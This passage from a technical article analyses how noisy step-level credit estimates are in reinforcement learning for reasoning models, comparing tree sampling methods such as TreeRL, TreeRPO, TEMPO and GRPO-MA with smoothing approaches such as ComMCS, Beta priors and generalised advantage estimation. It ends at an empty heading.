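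Even a mild bias can be as large as the step credit being estimated. Suppose that in the five-step example the policy's success rate on the problem has risen from 40 to 50 per cent. If unweighted old completions supply V̂_0 and new ones supply V̂_1, the idle first step receives an average credit of +0.10, as much as the useful second step should receive. Sampling more completions would not remove this error. If the old policy supplied both estimates, any improvement common to the two prefixes would cancel, and the difference would estimate the step's credit under the old policy.

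## Does sampling in a tree give less noisy credit for the same budget?

Tree sampling removes the need for a separate batch of completions from every prefix, which sharing completions between neighbouring steps still requires. The policy writes several alternative next steps from one prefix and continues each to a final answer, so each answer serves as a completion for every prefix it passed through. At a fixed number of completions, this can almost halve the variance of the credits for the alternatives at one prefix. Credits deeper in the tree are much noisier. Most published accuracy gains come with extra training data.

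### How a tree assigns credit

Each node in a sampling tree is a prefix. The root is the problem, a child extends its parent by a step or a longer stretch of text, and children of the same parent are siblings. Every path ends in a finished answer. A node's estimated success rate is the fraction of the answers below it that are correct, and the credit for the text a child adds is the child's estimate minus its parent's.

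Suppose the policy writes four alternatives for the next step and four completions of each. If the alternatives have 3, 2, 2 and 1 correct completions, the parent's estimated success rate is 8/16 = 0.50.

| Alternative | Estimated success rate | Child minus parent | Child minus average of siblings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

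The last two columns differ because the parent's average includes the child's own answers. When A does well, it raises the parent's estimate too, which hides part of its lead. With b children and m completions each,

child minus parent = (1 − 1/b) · (child minus average of the other b − 1 children)

The siblings are random draws from the policy, so their success rates average to the parent's true rate. A child's expected credit is therefore its true credit multiplied by (1 − 1/b). In the five-step example, step 4 has a true credit of +0.30. It would receive +0.225 on average as one of four alternatives and +0.15 as one of two.

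Comparing each child only with its siblings (a leave-one-out baseline) restores the credit to its full scale. But it also multiplies the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

The correction matters more in an irregular tree. If k of the parent's n answers pass through a child, the factor is 1 − k/n, which differs between siblings. If the original continuation at a fork has three answers below it and two new branches have one each, the factor is 0.4 for the original and 0.8 for each new branch. Two equally good steps would receive different credits only because the software sampled more answers below one of them.

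### Noise at a fixed number of completions

If the siblings have nearly equal success rates, the child's estimate has a variance of V(1 − V)/m, and the average of its siblings has a variance of V(1 − V)/(m(b − 1)). The two use different completions, so the variances add:

variance of the leave-one-out credit = [V(1 − V)/m] · b/(b − 1)

With four children, four completions from each (b = m = 4) and V = 0.5, each credit has a variance of 0.083 and a standard error of 0.29. Without a tree, estimating the same four credits requires separate completions from the parent and each of its four children. Splitting the same 16 completions evenly gives these five prefixes an average of 3.2 each and a standard error of 0.40. Using four completions for the parent and three for each child would lower the standard error only to 0.38.

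Separate sampling with equal batches has 2(1 − 1/b²) times the variance of tree sampling, where b is the number of children per node. The ratio is 1.5 for two children and about 1.9 for four, and it never exceeds 2.

This comparison assumes that all four credits are useful. If only one step of an existing solution needs credit, all 16 completions can start from the prefixes just before and after it, eight from each. The standard error is then 0.25, lower than the tree's 0.29. VinePPO's unbranched sampling suits this case, but a tree is better when training also uses the alternative steps.

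### Correlated answers and thin branches

Answers with a common ancestor are not independent, because a good step makes all the answers below it more likely to succeed. This reduces the information they provide about the root. Let τ² be the variance of the children's true success rates. Then

variance of the root's estimate = τ²/b + [V(1 − V) − τ²]/(bm)

If τ² = 0.05, V = 0.5 and b = m = 4, the variance is 0.0125 + 0.0125 = 0.025. Sixteen independent completions would give about 0.016, so the 16 answers in the tree give only as precise an estimate as ten independent ones.

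With a variance of 0.05, the alternatives typically differ from their average by 0.22, which is a lot for one step. In a fifty-step solution that starts at V = 0.5, the average squared credit is 0.005, and branching after a step with that squared credit would raise the variance of the root's estimate by only 6 per cent.

The loss is larger when the answers share a long stretch of text. If the first half of a solution accounts for half of the variance in correctness, τ² is 0.125, and sampling four first halves with four endings each gives a variance of 0.039. This uses as many tokens as ten full solutions, which would give a variance of 0.025. Independent solutions therefore give a less noisy estimate of the success rate at the root for the same number of tokens.

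Deep in the tree, each node has few answers below it. For example, a tree might start with four branches, each of which splits into four a third of the way through and into four again after two thirds. This tree has 64 answers and uses as much text as 28 full solutions. The table gives the standard error of its leave-one-out credit at V = 0.5 when siblings are nearly equal.

| Branching point | Answers below each child | Standard error |
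| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 16 | 0.14 |
| One third | 4 | 0.29 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 0.58 |

The last branches run to the end of the solution without splitting again. The success rate after the first step of such a branch is therefore estimated from one answer, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1. This score is exact for the finished answer, but every step in the final third of a solution receives the same credit, as it would with outcome reward. The standard error of 0.58 is the same as for an outcome score minus a baseline from three completions. It falls to 0.35 at V = 0.9, and late prefixes often have success rates near 0 or 1.

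The same number of tokens could instead produce 14 completions from each of three points in a single solution: the start, one third of the way through and two thirds of the way through. The credits for the first third and the second third would each have a standard error of 0.19. The tree's credits are more precise than these at its first level and less precise at its second, but the tree credits 84 stretches of text instead of three.

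Uneven branching can also bias the estimates. Suppose a node has two equally likely children with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, so its own rate is 0.5. If the weaker child has three answers below it and the stronger has one, the expected average over answers is 0.35. Sampling more answers in the same proportions would not correct this. The bias arises only if the number of branches depends on something related to success, which is plausible when a method branches where the model is uncertain. Weighting the children's estimates equally would avoid it.

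### Where published methods branch

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds branches at the tokens where the model is least certain what to write next. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) branches at fixed intervals. TEMPO, the method in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025), uses the tree that ordinary answers to one question already form because some of them begin with the same words.

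| Method | Branching points | Answers per question, method and baseline | Reported accuracy, baseline and method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TreeRL | Most uncertain tokens | 30 and 16 | 41.6% and 44.5%, average of six benchmarks |
| TreeRPO | Every 384 tokens | Up to 512 and 8 | 32.6% and 35.5%, average of four benchmarks |
| TEMPO | Wherever answers diverge | 6 and 6 | 87.6% and 91.0%, MATH |

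The TreeRL figures come from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the TEMPO figures from one with 4 billion, and the TreeRPO figures from a model with 1.5 billion.

*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Segment Policy Optimization, another method from 2025, as making the length of the credited segment adjustable. In a tree version, longer segments would mean fewer levels. For example, 64 answers can form six levels with two children per node or three levels with four. From the top level down, each node has 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 answers below it in the first tree and 16, 4 or 1 in the second. Fewer segments share the same total change in success rate in the three-level tree, so each credit tends to be larger and easier to distinguish from noise, even though the nodes don't have more answers below them. However,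 each credit also covers more text and may combine a useful step with a harmful one.

### TreeRL and the effect of more answers

TreeRL starts with six solutions to a question, finds the two most uncertain tokens in each, and writes two new continuations from each of those points, which gives 30 answers. On competition problems, this took 22,268 tokens per question, 12 per cent more than the 19,858 for 16 independent solutions. That is close to the 12.5 per cent expected if branching points are equally likely anywhere in a solution. Each new continuation would then be half a solution long on average, so the 30 answers would use as many tokens as 18 full solutions.

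Each of the six trees has seven stretches of text between branching points. One stretch leads to five answers, one leads to three, and the other five lead to one each. If the branching points are placed uniformly, those five contain about 78 per cent of the text. So for most tokens, TreeRL's credit is twice the answer's own score, minus the parent's average and the root's average.

Hou and colleagues add two differences, the node's success rate minus its parent's and the node's success rate minus the root's. They divide the sum by the square root of the number of answers below the node, because shared text appears in several training sequences. A node with nine answers below it appears nine times, so its total weight becomes 3 instead of 9.

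One TreeRL test separates the effect of better credit from that of more training data. Training on only 16 of the 30 answers gave an average accuracy of 41.3 per cent, slightly below the 41.6 per cent for 16 independent solutions. This suggests that most of TreeRL's gain came from having more answers to train on. Better credit may still have contributed with all 30, since removing the comparison with the parent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but that change affects the weight of each step as well as the noise.

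The gain was also small when another group tested TreeRL. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, trained two smaller models with TreeRL and with GRPO. Average accuracy was 21.7 per cent for TreeRL and 20.7 for GRPO with one model, and 30.3 and 30.1 with the other. Both models were less likely to produce at least one correct answer among many samples when trained with TreeRL than with GRPO.

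Yu and colleagues also found that the most uncertain tokens tend to cluster in a few short passages. At a fixed generation budget, branching at these tokens produced at least one correct answer for 12.0 per cent of problems, against 13.3 per cent for evenly spaced branches and 17.3 per cent for branches at the start of the most uncertain sentences. These figures measure how often the search finds a correct answer, not how noisy the credits are. But clustering should also make the credits less useful, because the tree then has several estimates of the success rate at almost the same place and none across long stretches of the reasoning.

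### TreeRPO's fixed branches

TreeRPO samples eight continuations of up to 384 tokens from every unfinished node, to a maximum depth of three. A full tree would have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 answers and up to about 224,000 tokens. This is about 24 times the maximum for the GRPO baseline, which samples eight answers of at most 1,152 tokens each, or about 9,200 tokens. Many branches finish early, so the real difference must be smaller, but the budgets still appear very unequal.

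Yang and colleagues compared TreeRPO with GRPO after the same number of training steps and did not vary the number of branches or the depth of the tree. The gain of 2.9 points could therefore come from less noise, more answers or more credited stretches of text. TreeRPO's solutions were also 18 per cent shorter on average, which reduces the compute needed to run the trained model but does not show how much compute training took.

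Their method also avoids inflating small differences, the problem described earlier for group-relative credits. It divides by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the siblings' average success rate, instead of by the standard deviation. Sibling success rates of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 give credits of −0.04 and +0.04 instead of −1 and +1.

A disadvantage of the new divisor is that one lucky finished answer on a hard question can have a very large effect. Finished answers score 0 or 1, so μ(1 − μ) is the variance of their scores, not the standard deviation. If one of eight siblings is correct, its credit is 0.875/0.109 = 8, compared with 2.65 when dividing by the standard deviation.

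TreeRPO also discards a sibling group if its highest and lowest estimates differ by 0.1 or less. This saves computation but removes little noise. If a group has eight siblings, each scored on a single answer with a true success rate of 0.5, their scores will differ more than 99 per cent of the time. Any difference makes the range 1, so the group is kept.

### TEMPO's implicit tree

TEMPO avoids the question of unequal sampling, because it uses the same six answers per question as GRPO. It estimates a prefix's success rate from the answers that share it, and credits each token with

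[ (answer's score − group average) + (rate after the token − rate before it) ] / standard deviation of the scores

The second difference is zero unless some answers diverge at that token. Once an answer has diverged from all the others, its estimated success rate is its own score, and every later token gets the ordinary GRPO credit.

TEMPO's added differences telescope, as step credits do. Suppose six answers split into two branches of three, with two correct answers in the first branch and one in the second. The average over all six is 0.50. A correct answer in the first branch gains 0.67 − 0.50 = +0.17 at the first split and 1 − 0.67 = +0.33 when it separates from the other two. The total is +0.50, which equals its score minus the group average. In effect, TEMPO adds the outcome credit a second time and divides it among the tokens where answers diverge.

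With so few answers, that division is mostly noise. If both beginnings have a true success rate of 0.5, the difference at the first split has a standard error of 0.20 before scaling, so a value of +0.17 could easily arise by chance.

TEMPO was still substantially more accurate than GRPO on MATH, scoring 87.0 per cent against 82.4 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 91.0 against 87.6 with the larger one. It also reached GRPO's best MATH accuracy about 1.4 times faster. More data cannot explain these gains, but larger updates at branching tokens might. Running GRPO with doubled credits at the same tokens would help test this, but Tran and colleagues did not do so. They also did not measure the variance of the credits.

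Two further tests do not settle what causes TEMPO's advantage. With groups of 3, 5, 7 and 9 answers, the advantage for the smaller model on MATH was only about 0.5 to 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.6 points in the main comparison. Performance also improved faster on questions whose answers branched more at the start of training. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the extra correction at branching tokens, but questions that produce more branching may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

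### Several answers to each line of thought

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of noise in a tree with one branching point. Their method, GRPO-MA (GRPO with Multi-Answer), samples b thoughts for each question and m answers for each thought. In the mathematics experiments, a thought is a plan that contains no calculations, and an answer includes both the full working and the result.

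The credit of a thought is its estimated success rate minus the average over all thoughts, divided by the standard deviation of those estimates. Let s be the standard deviation of the thoughts' true success rates, and let z_k be the distance of thought k's true rate from their average, measured in units of s. For answers that score 0 or 1, their result is

variance of thought i's credit ≈ [1/(m·s²)] · Σ_k [ 1(k = i) − 1/b − z_i·z_k/(b − 1) ]² · V_k(1 − V_k)

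The sum runs over all thoughts, and 1(k = i) equals 1 for the thought being credited and 0 for the others. Subtracting the group's average produces the 1/b term, and dividing by the spread produces the term after it.

As m increases, the whole expression falls in proportion to 1/m. As b increases with m fixed, it approaches V_i(1 − V_i)/(m·s²), which is above zero unless thought i always succeeds or always fails. More thoughts make the group's average and spread more precise, but they add no information about thought i's success rate.

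The result assumes that thoughts are independent of one another, as are the answers to each thought. It also assumes that the sampling temperature is fixed, no separate model predicts success rates, and the thoughts' true success rates differ. The formula is a first-order approximation that becomes accurate as m grows.

The approximation fails when the thoughts are almost equally good. With V = 0.5, m = 4 and s = 0.05, the limit for many thoughts gives a standard error of 5, but with four thoughts this kind of credit always lies between -1.5 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues checked independence by repeating the sampling ten times for each of 50 examples. They found weak correlations between thoughts, but ten repeats are too few to distinguish weak correlation from chance.

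They also measured how much the answers to one thought vary. In mathematics, the four answers disagreed for about 47 per cent of thoughts, and the average variance was 0.096, or 38.5 per cent of the maximum. The disagreement rate and average variance imply that they divided by four instead of three when calculating each variance, which underestimates variance in small samples. The corrected variance is about 0.128, or half of the maximum.

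### Precise credits and precise updates

The variance result is for the credit of one thought, but training averages over all of them. The table compares the two for nearly equal thoughts at V = 0.5, using leave-one-out credits that are not divided by the spread. The last column is calculated as if the update directions of different thoughts were unrelated, so their errors average out.

| Thoughts × answers | Standard error of one thought's credit | Noise variance in the average update |
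| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 1 | 0.58 | 0.083 |
| 16 × 1 | 0.52 | 0.017 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.29 | 0.021 |

Sampling four thoughts with four answers each estimates each thought's credit much more precisely than sampling 16 thoughts with one answer each. But it explores fewer thoughts, and the average update is slightly noisier because there are fewer credits to average. Its main advantage in training is that the model writes only four thoughts to get 16 answers.

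Wang and colleagues' claim that branching is "potentially necessary" is reasonable for estimating the credit of one particular thought accurately under their assumptions. It goes too far if applied to learning in general, because a raw policy gradient can also average out noise over many thoughts, although GRPO's division by the spread makes that averaging imperfect.

### What GRPO-MA achieved

The main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each task. For mathematics, it was trained once on each of 1,000 problems. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition and on grade-school problems (GSM8K). A gradient spike is an update more than ten times the average size.

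| Thoughts × answers | Seconds per training step | Gradient spikes | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 1 | 111 | 5 | 2.1% | 62.5% |
| 8 × 1 | 140 | 13 | 2.2% | 64.7% |
| 16 × 1 | 225 | 15 | 2.9% | 65.1% |
| 4 × 4 | 133 | 5 | 3.4% | 70.6% |

Sampling four answers per thought instead of one raised the time per step by 19 per cent, whereas sampling 16 thoughts instead of four doubled it. The 4 × 4 arrangement (four thoughts with four answers each) took 59 per cent as long as 16 × 1 (16 thoughts with one answer each) and was more accurate on both benchmarks. On programming tasks, 4 × 4 took half as long as 16 × 1, and its accuracy was 58.7 per cent compared with 57.8 on one benchmark and 6.7 compared with 6.3 on the other.

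The comparison with 4 × 1 combines two effects. Sampling more answers per thought reduces noise, but it also makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct. If none is, every credit is zero. In mathematics, 35 per cent of training steps had a correct answer with 4 × 4, compared with 19 per cent with 4 × 1. In a simulated robot task, the figures were 85 and 38 per cent, and success rates on familiar objects were 31.4 and 10.8 per cent. That task had no 16 × 1 run, which would have helped separate the two effects.

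The comparison with 16 × 1 is more informative because both arrangements have 16 answers. With 16 × 1, 43 per cent of mathematics training steps had a correct answer, more than with 4 × 4, yet accuracy was lower, so a larger supply of correct answers cannot explain the higher accuracy of 4 × 4. More precise credits might explain it, but the training objective also differed. GRPO averages over all the tokens in a response, while GRPO-MA averages over the thought and the answer separately and adds the two averages, which gives more weight to tokens in the shorter part.

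The number of gradient spikes does not follow the noise in individual credits either, so it must depend on something else as well. The 4 × 1 arrangement has the noisiest credits but only five spikes in mathematics, the same as 4 × 4 and fewer than 16 × 1. The 4 × 4 arrangement had fewer spikes than 16 × 1 on all seven tasks. It had fewer than 4 × 1 on four tasks, the same number on one and more on two.

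With a text-only model of 4 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics varied much less, from 17.5 per cent for 4 × 1 to 17.9 for 16 × 1 and 18.1 for 4 × 4. Each step with 4 × 4 still took only 55 per cent as long as with 16 × 1. Overall, the evidence that branching at this point saves time in producing 16 answers is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more useful for training.

Wang and colleagues also ran TreeRPO on a task where a model predicts a path of movement through an image. The average error was 188 for GRPO with 4 × 1, 165 for TreeRPO with segments of up to 128 tokens, 157 for TreeRPO with segments of up to 64 tokens, and 151 for GRPO-MA. Many responses were too short to branch with the longer segments, so TreeRPO behaved like GRPO on them. The best segment length therefore depends on how long the solutions are.

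### A larger tree with the same amount of training data

The most direct way to test the noise explanation is to estimate credits from more answers without training on more of them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*. Their method, DART, teaches a model to run Python code during long reasoning. At uncertain points in a solution, DART inserts a hint that makes the model write code, and the model continues from the result.

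The standard tree has eight answers. In the test, Li and colleagues enlarged it to 15, used all 15 to calculate the credits, and trained on a random eight.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 8 answers in the tree | Accuracy, 15 answers in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 73.47% | 73.61% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.56% | 66.81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.65% | 66.24% |

These differences are very small. Each AIME has 30 questions, and the percentages match 24 attempts at each. If so, the larger tree produced one more correct attempt out of 720 on the first AIME and nine more on the second, which could easily be chance. The probability of at least one success in eight attempts rose on all three benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

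If every estimate had used 15 answers instead of eight, its standard error would have fallen by 27 per cent. The actual reduction was probably smaller for much of the text, because each final branch still had only one answer below it. The larger tree also had more branching points, so the eight answers chosen for training may have been more varied. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that noise was limiting DART, but it doesn't show that reducing it further wouldn't help.

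Changing the credit rule had a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues kept the standard tree but gave every token in an answer the same GRPO-style credit, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on AIME 2024, 3.9 on AIME 2025 and 2.3 on GPQA-Diamond. The amount of sampling was the same, so credits from the tree evidently helped. Lower noise is only one possible reason. Because of the inserted hints, many branches are not ordinary samples from the policy, so the two credit rules can push training in different directions even with unlimited completions. The tree rule also rewards a branch with code when it succeeds where its siblings fail.

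## Can smoothing reduce the noise without erasing the credit?

Smoothing combines each estimated success rate with another value, such as the estimate at the next prefix, a prior guess or a trained model's prediction. Unlike tree sampling, it doesn't change which completions the model writes. Smoothing can make the estimated success rates considerably more accurate, but it improves step credits less, because it also tends to shrink the difference between the two success rates that defines each credit.

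### Why the raw estimate is hard to beat

As noted earlier, no unbiased estimate from the same K outcomes has a lower variance than the fraction of successes. Sun and colleagues prove this with the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be, given how much each observation reveals about the unknown quantity. The measure of what an observation reveals is its Fisher information, which is 1/[V(1 − V)] for one completion. K independent completions carry K times as much, and the bound is the reciprocal of the total:

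variance of any unbiased estimate ≥ V(1 − V)/K

The raw fraction has exactly this variance. For two separate batches, the lower bound on the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, so V̂_t − V̂_(t−1) is also the best unbiased estimate of the step's credit from the completions sampled before and after it. A better estimate requires additional information or some bias.

### Borrowing from the next prefix

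Compound Monte Carlo Sampling (ComMCS), which Sun and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, takes its additional information from completions that already exist. When the policy writes its own next step, the success rates after the possible next steps average to V_t. The estimate V̂_(t+1) is therefore also an estimate of V_t, and so is the combination

S_t = c · V̂_t + (1 − c) · V̂_(t+1)

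for any fixed weight c. V̂_(t+1) is the noisier of the two, because it also depends on which next step the policy happened to write. If τ² is the variance of the true success rates over possible next steps, then

variance of V̂_t = A = V_t(1 − V_t)/K

variance of V̂_(t+1) = B = A + τ²(1 − 1/K)

Sun and colleagues show that the two errors have zero covariance. The batches are separate, and V̂_t is right on average whichever step comes next. The variance of the combination is therefore c²A + (1 − c)²B. This is below A when c is between (B − A)/(B + A) and 1, and it is lowest at c = B/(A + B). The table gives the best case for K = 8 and V_t = 0.5.

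| Typical spread of next steps, τ | Best weight c | Completions with the same variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 10 |

The gain is largest when the next step hardly matters, since the second batch is then almost a repeat of the first.

Because τ is unknown, ComMCS estimates it from the verifier (the model that scores prefixes) during training. The verifier assigns a probability to each of nine success rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, and ComMCS treats these probabilities as the distribution of rates after the next step. It then computes the variance of the combination for each weight in a fixed list and uses the first weight that gives a lower variance than V̂_t alone. If no weight does, it keeps V̂_t. Finally, it draws a bell curve around the chosen value, with a width equal to the distance from that value to V̂_(t+1),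 and trains the verifier to reproduce the curve. These calculations add less than 1 per cent to the training time. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, estimates from eight completions with ComMCS had about the same variance as estimates from ten without it.

ComMCS uses the plug-in variance, which is zero when all eight completions agree, so it never smooths those estimates. Choosing the weight from the same outcomes also introduces a small bias. If the true rate is 0.9 and the weight is 0.9 unless all eight completions succeed, the combined estimate is too high by about 0.004 on average.

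### Tests with trained verifiers

Sun and colleagues trained verifiers on 180,000 solutions, with eight completions per prefix, and used them to choose the best of several candidate solutions to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. With 32 candidates, ComMCS raised accuracy from 23.6 to 25.8 per cent for a verifier based on DeepSeekMath 7B, while a verifier based on Qwen2.5-Math 7B stayed at 29.0 per cent. With 128 candidates, the DeepSeekMath verifier gained 1.6 points and the Qwen verifier gained 0.2.

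The larger gain depends partly on how many standard deviations are assumed to separate the bell curve's centre from V̂_(t+1). The curve's width depends on this number, which is unrelated to the completions. The table gives the DeepSeekMath verifier's accuracy with 32 candidates for three values of the number.

| Assumed distance | Without ComMCS | With ComMCS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation | 23.6% | 25.8% |
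| Two standard deviations | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Three standard deviations | 24.6% | 25.6% |

A test of fixed weights also makes it doubtful that lower variance explains the whole improvement. A weight of 0.99 gave 25.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 without smoothing, yet that weight can reduce a label's variance by at most 2 per cent. Most of the 1.6-point gain seems more likely to come from differences between training runs, although the results are averages over three random seeds and Sun and colleagues report that they passed a significance test.

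### What smoothing does to a difference

ComMCS was designed for success rates, and its unbiasedness holds on average over randomly drawn next steps. It does not hold for the particular step that a solution contains. Before step 4 of the five-step example the true rate is 0.60, and after it 0.90. With c = 0.9, the smoothed estimate before step 4 averages 0.63 in this solution. Solutions with worse next steps would bring the average back to 0.60, but the error in this one is proportional to the very credit we want to measure. Subtracting the smoothed estimate gives

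V̂_(t+1) − S_t = c · (V̂_(t+1) − V̂_t)

The true credit and the noise both shrink by the factor c, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A constant c would preserve the ranking of steps, but ComMCS chooses c separately for each prefix, so two equally useful steps could receive different credits.

Smoothing the estimates at both ends of step t gives a different result:

S_t − S_(t−1) = c · (estimated credit of step t) + (1 − c) · (estimated credit of step t + 1)

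This blend is less noisy than a single credit, partly because neighbouring errors are negatively correlated. With c = 0.5, the shared estimate V̂_t cancels, leaving half of V̂_(t+1) − V̂_(t−1). If the success rates are similar, the standard error is then half that of a raw credit. If both steps raise the success rate equally, the expected credit is unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio doubles. If only one of them has an effect, the two steps share its credit.

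The five-step example shows both effects. The table uses K = 8 and c = 0.5, with no smoothing of the final score.

| Step | True credit | Standard error, raw | Average smoothed credit | Standard error, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.12 |
| 2 | +0.10 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.24 | +0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | +0.30 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | +0.10 | 0.11 | +0.05 | 0.05 |

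Smoothing gives step 3 an average credit of +0.15, even though the step is idle, because it comes just before the decisive step. But the expected squared error for step 3 falls from 0.060 to 0.033, and it falls for the other four steps too. With eight completions per prefix, smoothing removes more error from noise than it adds through bias. With 200 completions per prefix, the same smoothing would make the squared error for step 3 almost ten times as large as it would be without smoothing, because more completions do not reduce the bias.

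Smoothing lowers each credit's expected squared error but makes it harder to tell which of steps 4 and 3 was decisive. The expected gap between their credits falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and the ratio of that gap to its standard error falls from 0.75 to 0.37.

### Shrinkage towards a prior

A Bayesian estimate combines the observed successes with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate was before sampling. The Beta family of distributions is convenient for this, because k successes in K completions simply turn a Beta(a, b) prior into Beta(a + k, b + K − k). A Beta(2, 2) prior favours moderate success rates and affects the estimate as much as two extra successes and two extra failures. With K = 8 the new estimate is

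(k + 2)/12 = (2/3) · V̂ + 1/6

Every estimate moves a third of the way towards 0.5, so eight successes out of eight give 0.83 instead of 1. At V = 0.5 the expected squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.014. At V = 0.9 it rises from 0.011 to 0.023, because the prior pulls the estimate away from the true rate. The shrunken estimate has the lower expected squared error for true rates between about 0.19 and 0.81.

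When we subtract two such estimates, the constant 1/6 cancels and the credit is two thirds of the raw difference. Its expected squared error is lower than the raw difference's whenever the true credit is smaller than 2.2 standard errors, which is true of every step in the five-step example. But every credit shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the steps and their signal-to-noise ratios don't change.

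Squared error can fall even when all the credit is erased. In a fifty-step solution with V_0 = 0.5, the average squared credit is 0.005, while the noise variance near V = 0.5 with eight completions is 0.0625. Setting every credit to zero, an extreme case, would therefore reduce the squared error by 92 per cent and remove all information about which steps mattered.

Shrinkage can also create false credit when it is stronger at one end of a step than at the other. The success rate after step 5 is exactly 1 and needs no prior, but the prior lowers the average estimate before the step from 0.90 to 0.77. Step 5 then gets an average credit of +0.23 instead of +0.10. The same error occurs when K varies between prefixes. If a step leaves the success rate unchanged at 0.9, but K is 8 before the step and 32 after it, the prior gives the step an average credit of +0.09 instead of 0.

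A prior on the credit itself avoids this, and can improve the ranking when some credits are noisier than others. If true credits are roughly normal around zero, with the fifty-step variance of 0.005, an estimated credit of +0.25 shrinks to about +0.02 near V = 0.5, but only to about +0.07 near V = 0.95, where sampling is less noisy. However, we must estimate the noise variance from the same few completions, and a normal prior suits solutions with many small credits better than those with a few large ones.

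### Success counts and reliability

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the Beta distribution to estimate how reliable a label is. They studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 completions per prefix and "hard" labels, which are "correct" if at least one completion succeeds. They call a "correct" label unreliable if the true success rate is below a chosen threshold, and prove that the probability of this falls as the number of successes rises. With a threshold of 0.25 and all success rates equally likely beforehand, the probability that the label is unreliable is 95 per cent after one success, 43 per cent after four and 1 per cent after eight.

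The counts helped Li and colleagues choose training data. They favoured solutions that contain both correct and incorrect labels and whose "correct" labels rest on many successes. With one base model, scorers trained on the best tenth of the solutions detected wrong steps with an F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for all the data and 62.9 for a random tenth. With another, the three scores were 64.6, 65.6 and 62.0.

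Training on the raw fraction of successes scored lower than training on the one-success label, at 61.5 versus 65.1 for the first model and 62.2 versus 65.6 for the second. Li and colleagues suggest that raw fractions make a model more likely to fit sampling noise. That may be part of the reason, but the test uses human judgements of whether each step is correct, and a success rate can misrepresent a step's correctness even with unlimited completions.

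Enough completions to estimate a success rate reliably may still be too few to estimate the credit, which is the difference between two rates. Suppose eight of 16 completions succeed before a step and ten of 16 succeed after it. Both true rates are very probably above 0.25. But if all success rates were equally likely before sampling, the probability that the step raised the rate is only about 76 per cent.

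### Generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, smooths credits along a solution. PPO normally applies it to a critic's predictions, but it works in the same way with Monte Carlo estimates. It adds the estimated credits of later steps to that of step t, with weights that decline by a factor λ at each step:

smoothed credit of step t = Â_t + λ·Â_(t+1) + λ²·Â_(t+2) + …

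where Â_t = V̂_t − V̂_(t−1), there is no discounting, and only the final answer earns a reward. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary difference. Setting λ = 1 makes the intermediate estimates cancel and leaves the final score minus V̂_(t−1), which is outcome reward with a baseline. Values in between replace V̂_t with a weighted average of all later estimates and the final score.

Take a step far from the end of a long solution, with success rates near V and an average squared credit of a². The random error around the true credit then has a variance of about

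[2/(1 + λ)] · V(1 − V)/K + a² · λ²/(1 − λ²)

The first term is sampling noise. Averaging later estimates can remove at most half of it, because the noise in V̂_(t−1) remains. The second term comes from real changes in success rate at later steps, which are unrelated to step t. The table uses K = 8, V = 0.5 and the fifty-step value a² = 0.005.

| λ | Variance from sampling | Variance from later steps | Standard error |
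| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.53 |

The last row uses the exact formula for outcome minus baseline because the approximation fails at λ = 1. The best choice, λ = 0.7, reduces the noise about as much as raising K from 8 to 12.

Smoothing can reduce noise without biasing training, because the credits of later steps average to zero over what the policy might write next and so do not change the expected raw gradient. With a critic, λ also determines how much of the critic's error enters the credit.

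The added credits do not average out when we judge the steps of a single solution. With λ = 0.7, the idle step 3 of the five-step example has an expected credit of +0.26, mainly because step 4 follows it. The method is therefore much better suited to training on many solutions than to finding the step that decided the outcome of one.

*TDRM* (2025) applies a related technique, temporal difference learning, which trains a process reward model's prediction for one prefix towards its predictions for later ones. The stated aim is smoothness, so that small changes in the reasoning do not cause disproportionate changes in the predicted success rate. This is a sensible guard against noise, but a small error such as a wrong sign may take the actual success rate from 0.9 to nearly 0. A model that is too smooth would spread that drop over several steps or miss much of it.

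### Longer steps

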